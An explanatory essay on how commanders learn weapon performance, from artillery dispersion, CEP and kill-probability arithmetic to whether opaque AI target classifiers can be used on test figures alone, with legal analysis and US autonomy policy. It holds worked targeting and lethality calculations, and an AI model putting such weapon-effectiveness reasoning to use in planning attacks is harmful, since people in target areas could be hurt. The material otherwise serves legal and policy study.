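# How commanders know weapon performance: firing tables, kill probabilities and opaque classifiers

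## What a commander is told about a weapon's performance

Armed forces describe weapons to the people who use them largely in numbers, such as how widely shells scatter at a given range, how likely one missile is to destroy a tank, and how many grenades in a hundred fail to explode. Testers get these numbers by firing the weapon many times and recording what happens. An officer who orders artillery fire on a crossroads needs the numbers but rarely needs to understand the weapon's engineering.

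Some weapons now leave part of the choice of target to a classifier, software that assigns what a sensor detects to a category such as "armoured vehicle". Developers train most modern classifiers on labelled examples instead of writing the rules by hand. Testers can measure how often a trained classifier is right, but nobody can fully explain how it reaches a particular answer. If commanders may use a shell knowing only how it performs, may they use an opaque classifier on the same terms? The answer depends on what the performance figures for older weapons mean, and users have misread even the simplest of those figures.

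### Scatter and offset

Ten shells fired from one howitzer at the same settings will land in ten different places, because each charge burns a little differently, shells vary slightly in weight and the wind shifts between rounds. Gunners call this scatter dispersion, and they call the centre of the group the mean point of impact. They measure dispersion by its probable error, which the U.S. Army and U.S. Marine Corps, in *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Field Artillery Manual Cannon Gunnery* (1996), define as an error "exceeded as often as it is not exceeded". Half the shots therefore land within one probable error of the mean point of impact, along the direction being measured.

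Gunners look up the probable error in a printed or computed firing table, which gives the gun settings for each range, corrections for weather and ammunition, and the expected scatter. In the manual's example, a 155 mm howitzer firing at 6,000 m with one particular propellant charge has a probable error of 15 m in range and 4 m in deflection (left or right). Measured along the line of fire, half the shells therefore land within 15 m of the centre, 82 per cent within 30 m, 96 per cent within 45 m and practically all within 60 m. The shells fall in an ellipse that is nearly four times as long as it is wide and lies along the line of fire.

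None of these distances is measured from the target. Testers at Aberdeen Proving Ground (1970), the US Army's range in Maryland, illustrated the difference with drawings of four targets. One shows a tight group of shots around the aiming point, another shows an equally tight group well away from it, and the other two show loose groups, one centred and one not. An off-centre group has different causes from a loose one. The map position of the target may be wrong, or the last wind measurement may be two hours old, and such an error moves every shot in the group the same way.

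*On the Misuse of Field Artillery Firing Tables* (Lebegern, 1973) gives figures for both. Lebegern worked at the US Army laboratory that compiled the tables, and used the example of an M109 howitzer whose crew corrects its aim from an observer's reports. All errors below are probable errors in range, in metres.

| Range to target | Scatter of the centre about the target | Scatter of shots about the group's centre | Combined |
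|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43 | 10 | 44 |
| 6,000 | 47 | 19 | 51 |
| 10,000 | 51 | 29 | 59 |
| 14,000 | 57 | 42 | 71 |

The combined figure is the square root of the sum of the squares of the other two. The firing table gives only the scatter about the group's centre. Anyone who quoted that as the howitzer's accuracy at 2,000 m would be out by a factor of more than four, and according to Lebegern people did this very frequently. The Army made the same mistake in a training test that required a unit to land its rounds from several missions in a box eight probable errors long. The test used the probable error from the table, which made the box 152 m long at 6,000 m. It should have been 408 m, based on the combined figure, and Lebegern thought the short box was one reason why some fully trained units failed.

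Part of the trouble is that "accuracy" has been used in two ways. Aberdeen's testers used it for the position of the group's centre alone, while Lebegern used it for centre and scatter together. The two errors also differ in that scatter varies from shot to shot, while the centre's offset is the same for every shot in a mission, however many the battery fires. The offset does vary from one mission to another, which is why it can have a probable error.

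### From CEP to kill probability

For bombs and missiles the usual figure is the circular error probable, or CEP: the radius of the circle around the aimpoint expected to contain half the shots. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 403 Volume 4* (2008), a glossary for firing ranges, lists both safety distances and probable damage among its uses. If the scatter is the same in every direction and centres on the aimpoint, the CEP alone gives the chance that a shot lands within any distance r:

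P(r) = 1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²)

Washburn (2002) derives the formula from the normal distribution, or bell curve, in *Notes on Firing Theory*, teaching notes from the US Naval Postgraduate School. If the error in each direction has standard deviation σ, the chance of missing by more than r is exp(−r²/2σ²). That chance is one half when r equals 1.1774σ, so 1.1774σ is the CEP, and rewriting the expression in terms of the CEP produces the formula. The chance of landing within one CEP is 0.5, and within two CEPs it is 0.94. Washburn warns that people also apply the formula where it is at best approximate, for example where the error along the line of fire is much larger than the error across it. The howitzer, with errors of 15 m along and 4 m across, is one example.

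A commander also wants to know the single-shot kill probability, which is the chance that one shot achieves a defined level of damage to a defined target. A hypothetical weapon has a CEP of 10 m and destroys its target if it lands within 15 m and explodes. The ratio r/CEP is 1.5, so the chance of landing close enough is 1 − 2^(−1.5²) = 0.79. The fuze works nine times in ten, so the single-shot kill probability is 0.79 × 0.9 = 0.71. If two shots succeed or fail independently, the chance that both fail is (1 − 0.71)² = 0.08, and the chance that at least one destroys the target is 0.92.

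That last step assumes that the shots are independent. If the whole miss comes from an error in the target's reported position, both shots land on the same spot. The second shot then helps only if the first one's fuze fails, and the chance for the pair is 0.79 × 0.99, or 0.78. Washburn handles errors common to all shots separately for this reason. A large position error reduces the chance much further, even though the CEP is still 10 m. If the reported position is 40 m out, a shot must land at least 25 m from the centre of its own group to come within 15 m of the target. By the formula, only 1.3 per cent of shots land that far out in any direction, and most of those go in the wrong direction.

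The sharp edge at 15 m is a simplification that Washburn calls a "cookie cutter"; the effect of fragments, in particular, decreases gradually with distance. A bomb's kill probability also depends on how "kill" is defined. The *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998) lists separate criteria for loss of mobility, loss of firepower and catastrophic destruction, among others. Planners may count a parked aircraft as damaged if it cannot take off for four hours, or for 24, or not until it can be used only for spare parts.

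### Duds and danger areas

The dud rate is the share of munitions that fail to explode as intended. If faulty fuzes are the only cause, the dud rate is 100 per cent minus the fuze reliability, so the invented weapon has a dud rate of 10 per cent. British range staff call an unexploded munition a "blind". The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 403 Vol 1 Pt 1* (2015) defines the term to cover failure from any cause, not only a faulty fuze.

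In *Calculating Dud and Misfire Percentage Rates*, a US Army course text, a unit uses 30 grenades and finds two duds, a rate of 7 per cent. That is above the 5 per cent at which it must report a defect. Figures from samples this small are unreliable, because a batch with a true dud rate of exactly 5 per cent would still produce two or more duds in 30 about 45 per cent of the time. Low rates are also expensive to prove, because testers must fire about 300 munitions without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the dud rate is below 1 per cent. *Testing to Ensure Compliance with 1% Unexploded Ordnance (UXO) Limitations* (Sparrow, Tretiak and colleagues, 2014) describes a US law that bans selling or transferring cluster munition technology unless no more than 1 per cent of the submunitions remain unexploded. The limit applies across the whole range of environments in which the buyer is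 meant to use them, not only on hard, flat ground.

A weapon danger area is the ground and airspace that a weapon's shots or fragments may reach. Outside it, the risk is below a stated level. The area matters most to people who are not the target, such as friendly troops and anyone living beside a range. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's 2008 definition, the area holds only for the normal firing conditions specified in the weapon's publications. A crew that breaks the range orders may put a shot outside the area.

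### Who produces the figures and who uses them

In the United States, Army ballisticians compile firing tables from test shots and physics. The Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness, a Pentagon programme dating from 1968, provides data on the effectiveness of non-nuclear weapons. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, reviews the programme each year. Its review for fiscal year 2025, *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, lists three kinds of data behind the estimates: the weapon's damage mechanisms and reliability, the target's vulnerability, and the accuracy of delivery. The programme's users hold some 18,000 accounts and include military staffs, coalition partners and national laboratories. That year its tools and data supported more than 500 packages of strikes.

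Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *DSA 03.OME Part 3 (JSP 403)* (2019), the procurement team responsible for a weapon draws up its danger area, with advice from ordnance-safety specialists as necessary. The team must then get the equipment sponsor's approval and record the area in the weapon's safety case, the file of argument and evidence that the weapon is safe to use.

Commanders usually receive weapon data through a staff. As the U.S. Air Force described it in 1998, specialists called weaponeers compute a probability of damage for various combinations of aircraft, bomb and fuze. Planners multiply it by the chance that the aircraft gets through the enemy's defences, then take their recommendations to the commander. The Air Force's example shows how a probability alone can mislead. A force has a 0.70 chance of damage against a parking area holding ten aircraft, and 0.40 against another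 holding 30. The first attack destroys seven aircraft on average and the second twelve. To choose well between them, the commander needs to know the number of aircraft and the definition of damage, but not the fragment counts and penetration tests from which the probabilities came.

### What testers can measure in a classifier

The mathematics applies fairly easily to classifiers. Washburn notes that the calculations for weapons killing targets work equally well for sensors detecting them, because they require only an event that either happens or does not. A classifier's detection rate is the share of real targets that it recognises as targets. Its false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it mistakes for targets. If a classifier recognises 180 of 200 armoured vehicles in a test, its detection rate is 0.9. If it also labels 20 of 1,000 lorries, buses and tractors as armoured vehicles,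 its false-alarm rate is 0.02.

The detection rate can be multiplied by the chance of destruction calculated earlier. If the classifier directs the invented weapon to fire one shot at each vehicle it recognises, an armoured vehicle in the area has a 0.9 × 0.71 = 0.64 chance of being destroyed. The false-alarm rate needs more care, because it is a share of the non-targets, not of the alarms. In a district with 10 armoured vehicles and 990 others, the classifier will on average flag nine armoured vehicles and about 20 others. Roughly two alarms in three are then false, even though the software correctly passes over 98 per cent of the other vehicles. To foresee this, a commander needs to know both rates and roughly how many armoured and other vehicles are in the area.

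Developers can trade one rate against the other. A classifier typically gives each object a score, and a stricter threshold for declaring a target reduces false alarms but makes the classifier miss more tanks. Both rates are also specific to the test's operating conditions, such as range, weather, terrain, viewing angle and enemy concealment.

The false-alarm rate has no exact equivalent among the figures for a shell. Dispersion makes a shell land some distance from the gunner's target, but a false alarm sends the weapon to the wrong object, and a smaller circular error probable (CEP) makes it more likely to hit that object.

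A system is opaque when people know its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Trained classifiers are opaque because of how developers make them. A training program compares the classifier's answers with the labels on a large set of example images and adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, often millions of them, to reduce the errors. No engineer chooses these numbers. Engineers can print out every one and repeat the calculation exactly, but they generally cannot find in them a reason such as "tracks, turret, long barrel", or work out in advance which unfamiliar images the classifier will get wrong. The classifier may have come to rely on the churned mud around the tanks in its training pictures, and a test on pictures with the same mud would not expose this.

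The U.S. Army and U.S. Marine Corps acknowledge in their gunnery manual that a shell leaving the muzzle is subject to variables nobody fully understands, and that gunners cannot accurately predict how muzzle velocity will change over the first few rounds. But ballisticians have equations for the rest of the flight, and can calculate the effect of a headwind or a cold charge before anyone fires. With a trained classifier, usually the only way to learn how a change in the scene affects the output is to run the classifier on the changed scene.

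### The legal rules

Four legal ideas govern how a commander may use these figures. The main treaty text is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Under the protocol, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage. The U.S. Air Force's 1998 guide joins those two conditions with "or", which is looser. The rule also forbids weapons that attackers cannot direct at a specific military objective, so a weapon's scatter bears on whether it is lawful.

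Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The test depends on what the commander could expect before the attack, not on its outcome. That expectation comes from a damage estimate, in which staff forecast the harm to people and objects near the target.

Those who plan or decide on an attack must take feasible precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose weapons and methods with the aim of avoiding or at least minimising civilian harm. States commonly read "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances at the time.

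Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Reviewers do this work before any commander receives the weapon, so there is not yet any record of its use in combat.

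## The case that tested performance is enough

To apply the proportionality rule, a commander needs a forecast of the civilian harm from an attack. If testers measured a classifier's detection rate and false-alarm rate under conditions like those of the attack, staff can use both rates directly in the forecast. Knowing how the classifier produces its outputs improves the forecast only if it gives the commander a reason to expect results different from those in the tests.

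The argument can even count against explainable weapons. Suppose a commander has two kinds of drone for hunting armoured vehicles. One follows hand-written rules, so anyone can trace its decisions, but it mistakes 5 per cent of lorries for targets. The other uses an opaque classifier and mistakes 1 per cent. If they are otherwise equal, the duty to minimise civilian harm favours the opaque drone. The traceable drone would attack five times as many lorries, although an officer could explain each attack afterwards.

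### Knowing when a weapon works

*Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) starts from autonomous weapons that armed forces have used for decades. Once activated, these weapons can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Some are missiles that home in on enemy radar emissions, and others are ships' guns that fire at incoming missiles mainly on the basis of speed and heading. Most contain no AI. Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, holds that soldiers can use such weapons responsibly if they can predict how the weapons will behave where they plan to use them. Soldiers have to know when a weapon works and when it fails, and act accordingly. Knowing why might help them learn faster, but they have never had to learn how to design or repair a weapon in order to use it.

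In 2024 Wood expected much military AI to remain simple enough for people to follow. Automatic target recognition has since become common. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that it was routine in the war in Ukraine by 2026, so Wood's argument about opaque systems matters more now than when he made it.

Wood argues that users need to predict how a system will respond to a given input. Critics say that trained software is inherently unpredictable because it will meet situations that its training did not include. Wood replies with the example of a drone sent to map a network of tunnels. Nobody can know in advance what the drone will do, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels, but the same is true of soldiers sent on that mission and of a computer program with completely fixed rules. Wood then grants, for the sake of argument, that opacity makes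 a system's responses harder to predict, and asks whether explanations would help.

If the weapon operates without supervision, nobody can read an explanation during the mission. An explanation given beforehand would have to cover every viewing angle, temperature and kind of lighting that might affect the software. A list short enough to use would omit some of the cases that matter.

A human supervisor could read a classifier's explanations as they arrive, but would often have only seconds to decide. Wood doubts that the explanations would help much, and cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. An image classifier produced heat maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that counted towards an answer. For one photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the first map might well conclude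 that the classifier had recognised the dog for good reasons. Richer explanations might avoid this, but they might require the supervisor to be a computer scientist as well as a soldier, and they would take longer to read.

Wood also worries that explanations could create false confidence. Officers might assume that anyone trained on one explainable system can supervise another, although each system has quirks that a brief explanation leaves out. Armed forces might treat explainability as a formality and send a weapon into battle without anyone who knows it well. Wood presents these as risks and has no measurements of how often they occur. The husky example shows that one kind of explanation can mislead, but not that explanations generally do.

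Wood does want engineers to have explanations. If a drone attacks a tractor, engineers who can find out what the software responded to can correct its training more quickly. He thinks explanations are most useful before the weapon is in use and after something has gone wrong.

### Handlers and dogs

Wood models the use of opaque software on the use of combat assault dogs. Nobody can inspect a dog's reasons, but armies work with dogs because thorough training makes them largely predictable to their handlers. A good handler knows when the dog will behave, when its behaviour is uncertain and when it will reliably misbehave. An animal psychologist might explain the dog's behaviour better than the handler can and still be worse at predicting it.

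Wood makes the same point with a pet dog, Buddy, who sniffs in at least six ways, one of which means there is food nearby. A stranger could learn that this sniffing is faster and more frantic than the others, but wouldn't know how fast the others are. Wood concludes that each AI-enabled weapon, or small group of linked weapons, should have a dedicated handler, ideally one who has trained alongside it. He thinks it reasonable to hold dog handlers responsible for mistakes.

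If Wood is right, users can do without an account of the software's reasoning, but they need long experience of how the system behaves in many settings, including those where it goes wrong. This comparison therefore doesn't show that test figures are enough. A handler who has spent a year with a dog knows far more than its success rate. A commander who receives a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02 is closer to a stranger who has only heard about the dog's sniffing.

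Unlike dogs, copies of the same classifier respond alike to the same input, so a handler can learn from hundreds of exercises with different copies. This is useful if the weapon destroys itself in its first attack. But every copy also has the same weaknesses, and a software update can change every copy's behavior at once, so that the handler's experience no longer applies.

Wood's main example of failure is the 1988 shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655. The crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and killed all 290 people aboard. He attributes this to poor cooperation between the crew, their equipment and other units, including too much confidence in the ship's Aegis combat system and a badly designed interface. Since engineers could have explained how Aegis worked, the case is good evidence that using an explainable system can still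 end in disaster, but not that explanations are unnecessary when a system is opaque.

Wood's argument does not cover weapons that keep learning after release, because their behaviour may drift from what testers saw. He also assumes that states act in good faith and set their systems to keep false alarms low, even if they miss more real targets as a result. States would favour fewer false alarms because Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

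A state that is losing a war may be tempted to relax that setting. The detection rate would then rise, and a commander who knew only that rate would think the weapon had improved, even though it was attacking more buses and tractors. The assumption can hold only if someone sets a limit on the false-alarm rate and tells commanders when it changes.

### Relying on the state's review

Someone other than the commander can establish that a weapon is fit for use. William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, writes in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that commanders have traditionally been able to assume the weapons they receive are lawful, because states should not acquire weapons that break the law that applies to them. He thinks they may assume the same of AI, whether it selects targets itself or advises a human who does. The commander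 must stay within any limits set by the legal review or the concept of use, the document in which the state explains how its forces should use the system.

Artillery already works this way. A gunner uses a firing table without repeating the test shots behind it, and a British range crew relies on a danger area that the procurement team has drawn up. An army could hardly fight if every user had to verify every weapon.

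Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to require more of it where a mistake would do more harm. He suggests that, on a scale from zero to ten, a decision to use a nuclear weapon might require a ten, and anything else involving force would probably require a high or very high score. If testers can measure trustworthiness at all, states could set a threshold for each use, and testers could report whether a system meets it. But Boothby doubts that good test results are enough to show that a system is trustworthy, since software may reach right answers for wrong reasons.

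The commander can rely on the review only for the uses it covered, and reviewers need only consider the circumstances in which the state intends to use the weapon. According to Boothby, if the intended use changes, the state must take further legal advice. Tests should match the kind, source and quantity of data that the software will receive in service, and the tasks it will perform. Testers should also check whether the system reliably warns its operator when it malfunctions.

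A further limit is that approving a weapon, whatever its type, does not make every use of it lawful. A soldier can commit a crime with a lawful rifle, and a commander can use an approved drone in a disproportionate attack. Approval lets the commander assume that the weapon is generally lawful, but it does not settle whether a particular drone should fly over a particular town at four in the afternoon, when the schools have just closed.

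### A drone that mistakes school buses

Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former adviser to the US State Department, considers a case of this kind in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). His hypothetical drone circles over an area until it detects an armoured vehicle, then dives into it and explodes. In tests it recognises armoured vehicles 99 per cent of the time, but it also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. Trumbull regards this as unacceptable at first sight, because destroying one armoured vehicle is a modest gain compared with the risk of killing a busload of children. Whether the error rate is acceptable also depends on the ratio of buses to armoured vehicles.

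Trumbull proposes changing how the commander uses the drone, rather than retraining the classifier or looking inside it. The drone flies at night, when children are unlikely to be on a bus. The operator finds out where the schools are and programs the drone to stay at least 500 feet (about 150 m) away from them, because buses usually spend the night in school car parks. In towns, the operator chooses a smaller munition to protect people near a correctly identified target.

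| Limit on use | What it reduces | What must be true on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Fly only at night | People aboard any bus the drone attacks | Buses are empty at night |
| Keep 500 feet from schools | Buses the drone encounters | Buses are parked at schools, the operator's map shows every school, and the drone's navigation works |
| Use a smaller munition | Harm to people near an armoured vehicle | The blast is as small as the tests showed |

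An invented example shows how much the first two limits can reduce the risk. Suppose a week of daytime flights would detect 20 buses carrying 15 children each. If the classifier mistakes one bus in ten for a target, the drones attack two buses on average, with 30 children aboard. At night and away from schools, the same number of flights might detect one bus, with an average of 0.1 people in it. The expected number of people aboard attacked buses is then 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The limits reduce the expected number by a factor of 3,000 without changing the classifier's error rate.

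The limits protect different things. Flying at night saves lives because the buses are empty, but an empty bus is still a civilian object, and the drone is no better at distinguishing civilian from military objects. Keeping away from schools prevents attacks on buses parked there, but if the town keeps its buses in a depot, the operator needs to exclude the depot. A smaller munition does little to protect people on a bus, since anything that can disable an armoured vehicle will probably destroy a bus.

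The law does not require certainty, and Trumbull points out that commanders have never had it. For example, people may walk into the target area after a long-range missile is launched. Commanders must make reasonable judgements in good faith, using the information they have or should have. An autonomous weapon can extend the uncertainty over a larger area and a longer time. One that searches 100 square miles (about 260 square kilometres) for 24 hours might find a tank in an empty field or on a busy street, and the commander has to allow for both. A shorter flight over a smaller area makes the outcome easier to forecast, whatever software the weapon uses.

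Someone has to provide for these limits before the drone reaches a unit. An operator can exclude school areas only if the developer has included that function, and can choose a smaller munition only if one is available. Trumbull therefore addresses developers as much as commanders, and adds that operators need appropriate training on the weapon.

### What US policy requires

The United States has written much of this qualified position into policy. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, usually called Directive 3000.09, took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, so newer rules may have replaced some of those from 2023.

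Under the 2023 text, testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request further input from the operator. The directive sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false-alarm rate, although it requires a senior official to oversee the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

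Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and must be able to see the system's status. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that trained operators must be able to understand the controls so that they can make informed decisions about using the weapon. Training must teach operators and commanders what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. These requirements resemble Wood's requirement that users know when a weapon works and when it fails.

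The directive requires technology and data that "relevant personnel" can see into, audit and explain, but it does not specify who those personnel are. The rule fits Wood's argument well if they are engineers and testers, but requires more than Wood thinks necessary if they include the commander who orders the attack.

Three senior officials would have to approve Trumbull's drone before formal development and again before it entered service. Some other weapons are exempt from this review, such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it in urgent cases. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, expected enemy countermeasures or intended surroundings differ substantially from the approved version's. After the weapon enters service, the armed forces must monitor for changes in surroundings,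 data and use that could cause failures.

The directive requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not require a human to approve each attack, a common misconception that War on the Rocks, an online defence publication, has tried to correct. The quoted phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A draft bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June 2026 would write the review process into law and require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon. It would also create a record of failures and near misses, which could show whether the rates from testing hold in service.

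How well the policy works depends on who does the testing and how much time they have. The draft bill relies on the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, to check performance in realistic conditions, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two thirds. A week after the presidential memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited human judgement.

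### Where the figures must hold

If an opaque classifier makes false alarms six times as often in the field as it did in tests, the choice between the two lorry-spotting drones is reversed, because the opaque one now mistakes 6 per cent of lorries for targets and the traceable one still mistakes 5 per cent. Wood's user no longer knows when the weapon fails, which is the one thing the user had to know. Boothby's commander may have done nothing wrong if the place was within the limits the state had set, but that does not protect people on the road.

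Trumbull's limits on where and when the drone flies leave much more room for error in the classifier's figures. If the drone mistakes six buses in ten at night, the expected number of people aboard the buses attacked rises from 0.01 to 0.06, compared with 30 by day at the tested rate. The limits depend less on the classifier's accuracy than on where the buses park and whether anyone uses them after dark, and a staff can investigate both by ordinary means. In wartime the staff may find that school buses also carry evacuees at night, which would make night attacks more dangerous.

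The safest limit is to use the weapon only where there are no civilians. Wood makes a similar point about AI pilots in dogfights, where opacity matters less because there is little chance of attacking the wrong kind of target. Over empty desert, a classifier with a very high false-alarm rate would waste munitions on rocks and wrecks, and the main people at risk would be friendly troops. But this limit also rules out attacking tanks in towns, and an army may want the drone for exactly those attacks.

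Setting narrower limits requires knowing what the classifier confuses with a target. Trumbull's operator keeps the drone away from schools because testers showed it school buses and recorded its mistakes. If they never showed it a combine harvester, the operator has no reason to keep the drone away from farms at harvest time.

A limit can also take the weapon outside the conditions of its tests. If testers measured the one-in-ten rate in daylight, the rate at night might be better or much worse, because the sensor receives different input. The commander has to judge which differences between the test range and the place of use matter. A gunner knows that a cold charge changes how far a shell flies and that the colour of the ground does not, but the colour of the ground might greatly affect an opaque classifier.

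## The case that opaque classifiers need more than test figures

A classifier that recognises tanks by the churned mud around them can pass a test in which only the tanks stand in mud. In his Lieber Institute article, Boothby warns that a method that gives right answers for the wrong reasons could later give disastrously wrong ones.

### Right answers for wrong reasons

In a hypothetical example, a classifier mistakes 1 per cent of lorries on tarmac for armoured vehicles, but 60 per cent of lorries on churned ground. Testers show it 990 lorries on tarmac and ten on churned ground. They can expect about ten false alarms from the first group and six from the second, so they correctly report a false-alarm rate of 1.6 per cent. An army then uses the weapon in a farming district after a week of rain, where half the lorries are on churned ground, and the rate there is 30.5 per cent.

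A bigger test of the same kind would have given no warning. Testing 100,000 lorries in the same proportions would only have measured the 1.6 per cent rate more precisely. A statistical margin of error allows for chance in which lorries the testers picked, but not for a different mix of scenes.

The testers could have found the fault by sorting their results by type of ground, because six errors in ten would have stood out. But they would have had to think of checking the ground, and they had as much reason to check shadow, paint, load or season. An engineer who could see that the classifier was responding to soil would have asked straight away for more pictures of lorries in mud. Testers can use explanations in this way to decide what to test next, and the commander doesn't need to see them.

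Artillery testers need such help less, because a shell's range changes gradually with the gun's elevation and the temperature of the charge. Shots at two settings are therefore a good guide to the settings in between. In *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), who work on data science for the Dutch armed forces, warn against expecting war to be so gradual. Their example is planning software that assumes small changes in its inputs will have small, predictable effects. Testers make a similar assumption if they use a classifier's results in sunshine and heavy rain to predict how it will perform in drizzle.

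However, explanations may fail under the same conditions as the classifier. According to Lindelauf and Meerveld, the explainability of object-detection software often degrades when the data change. An engineer might get a clear account of how the classifier handles lorries on tarmac but a useless one for lorries in mud. Testers could instead photograph every kind of vehicle on every kind of ground, which would expose the classifier's reliance on soil even if they had not suspected it. The argument shows that an average from one set of tests is not enough, but leaves open whether the missing knowledge must come from explanations or could come from more varied tests.

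### Foresight from design to attack

Varied tests have limits too, because nobody can list every scene in which a complex system might fail. In *Algorithmic fog of war*, Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers (2021) trace this and other difficulties through the life of a weapon. They argue that the law of armed conflict depends on foresight, and that opacity weakens foresight at each stage.

They begin with why armed forces automate weapons, which is to react faster and to keep weapons working when the enemy jams the radio link. For both purposes, armed forces use autonomous weapons in cities and enemy-held territory, which vary too much for programmers to describe in rules, so developers train the software instead. The least traceable software therefore tends to be used in the places that testers find hardest to reproduce. The Israeli Guardium, an unmanned ground vehicle, was an easier case because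 it operated autonomously only along the Gaza border, which was well mapped and changed little.

During development, reviewers must establish that the weapon can distinguish military from civilian targets. To do this, they need to know its reliability, which Kwik and van Engers define, following an engineering textbook, as the probability of satisfactory performance for a given time under specified operating conditions. Opaque software makes it hard to guarantee that performance will carry over from the test data to real scenes. A system can also be opaque as a whole even if engineers understand each of its parts, so testing navigation and target recognition separately may not reveal how the two behave together.

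Kwik and van Engers cite a strict legal standard that makes a weapon unlawful if there is more than a remote possibility that it will behave unforeseeably. They accept that the law does not demand perfect accuracy and that one malfunction does not make a weapon unlawful. But they want states to decide how much reliability is acceptable when nobody can rule out a bizarre failure. They also compare explanations to the working that examiners ask students to show, which reveals whether a student understands the subject or has only reached the right answer.

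Before the weapon enters service, reviewers can approve it with conditions on where and how units may use it. These conditions help only if someone has found the weapon's weaknesses and passed them on. In the 2003 Iraq war, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Investigators found that a main cause was too little attention during design to discovering the system's weaknesses, which left operators unaware of them. Patriot did not use a modern trained classifier, so the case supports searching thoroughly for weaknesses in any complex weapon rather than making a special rule for opaque ones.

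A commander about to use a weapon has to forecast the harm from the attack. For a shell, that means considering wind, visibility and distance. For an autonomous weapon, it also means considering how many other people and machines are nearby, whether they are friends, enemies or bystanders, and how the enemy might try to deceive the software. Kwik and van Engers concede that an officer about to attack cannot audit an algorithm, and that requiring the officer to interpret it would probably be neither reasonable nor efficient. The officer needs a working understanding of how the weapon will behave in that place, and knowing how its outputs depend on its inputs would probably be enough.

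This is close to Wood's position, since he too would give explanations to engineers and practical knowledge to users. But Wood treats the engineers' explanations as useful, while Kwik and van Engers think the law may require them. They find no explicit ban on opaque AI, but conclude that a state that gave up all interpretability for performance would not comply with the law. They object to *fully* opaque systems, and opacity comes in degrees. With some trained software, engineers can at least roughly rank which input features matter most. A state that did this, tested widely and turned the results into conditions of use would meet much of the objection, even if it could not explain any single attack.

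### The price of explanations

Making software easier to explain can make it less accurate. *Algorithmic fog of war* does not settle how to balance explainability against performance. The pair's later chapter, *Performance or Explainability?* (2023), proposes that the law set a minimum for each and that performance take priority once a system meets both.

Suppose a state scores explainability from zero to ten and requires at least four. It also rejects any drone that mistakes more than 4 per cent of lorries for targets.

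| Drone | Lorries mistaken for targets | Explainability score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 5 per cent | 9 | Rejected as too inaccurate |
| Partly explainable classifier | 2 per cent | 5 | Chosen |
| Opaque classifier | 1 per cent | 2 | Rejected as too opaque |

If the state lowered the minimum explainability to two, it would have to choose the opaque drone. If the test figures held, the stricter minimum would lead to ten more lorries being attacked by mistake for every 1,000 the drones met. The stricter minimum could still save lives overall if explanations let engineers find a fault that would have multiplied the opaque drone's errors in the field. A state can use the rule to choose once it has set the two minimums, but most of the dispute is about where to set the one for explainability. There is also no settled way to score explainability, though Boothby reports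 that work on measuring opacity is under way.

### Learning from mistakes

When a soldier attacks the wrong vehicle, an investigator can ask what the soldier saw and thought. Boothby thinks the key difference between human and AI errors is that people can identify, understand and learn from a human mistake, but may not discover what went wrong with an AI in time, or at all. If he is right, an opaque weapon that starts with the same error rate as a soldier may be worse in the long run, because its errors are harder to reduce.

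States also have a legal duty to prevent violations from recurring. Kwik and van Engers infer that after an unlawful attack caused by a malfunction, the user must find and correct the cause or withdraw the weapon. If other weapons run the same software, they all need the correction. A drone that destroys itself on impact may also destroy the evidence, and the user may learn of the mistake late. *Risks to IHL Compliance* (Kwik 2026), a set of slides for a military-law audience in Brussels, lists the delay before users notice a weapon's effects among the factors that matter legally.

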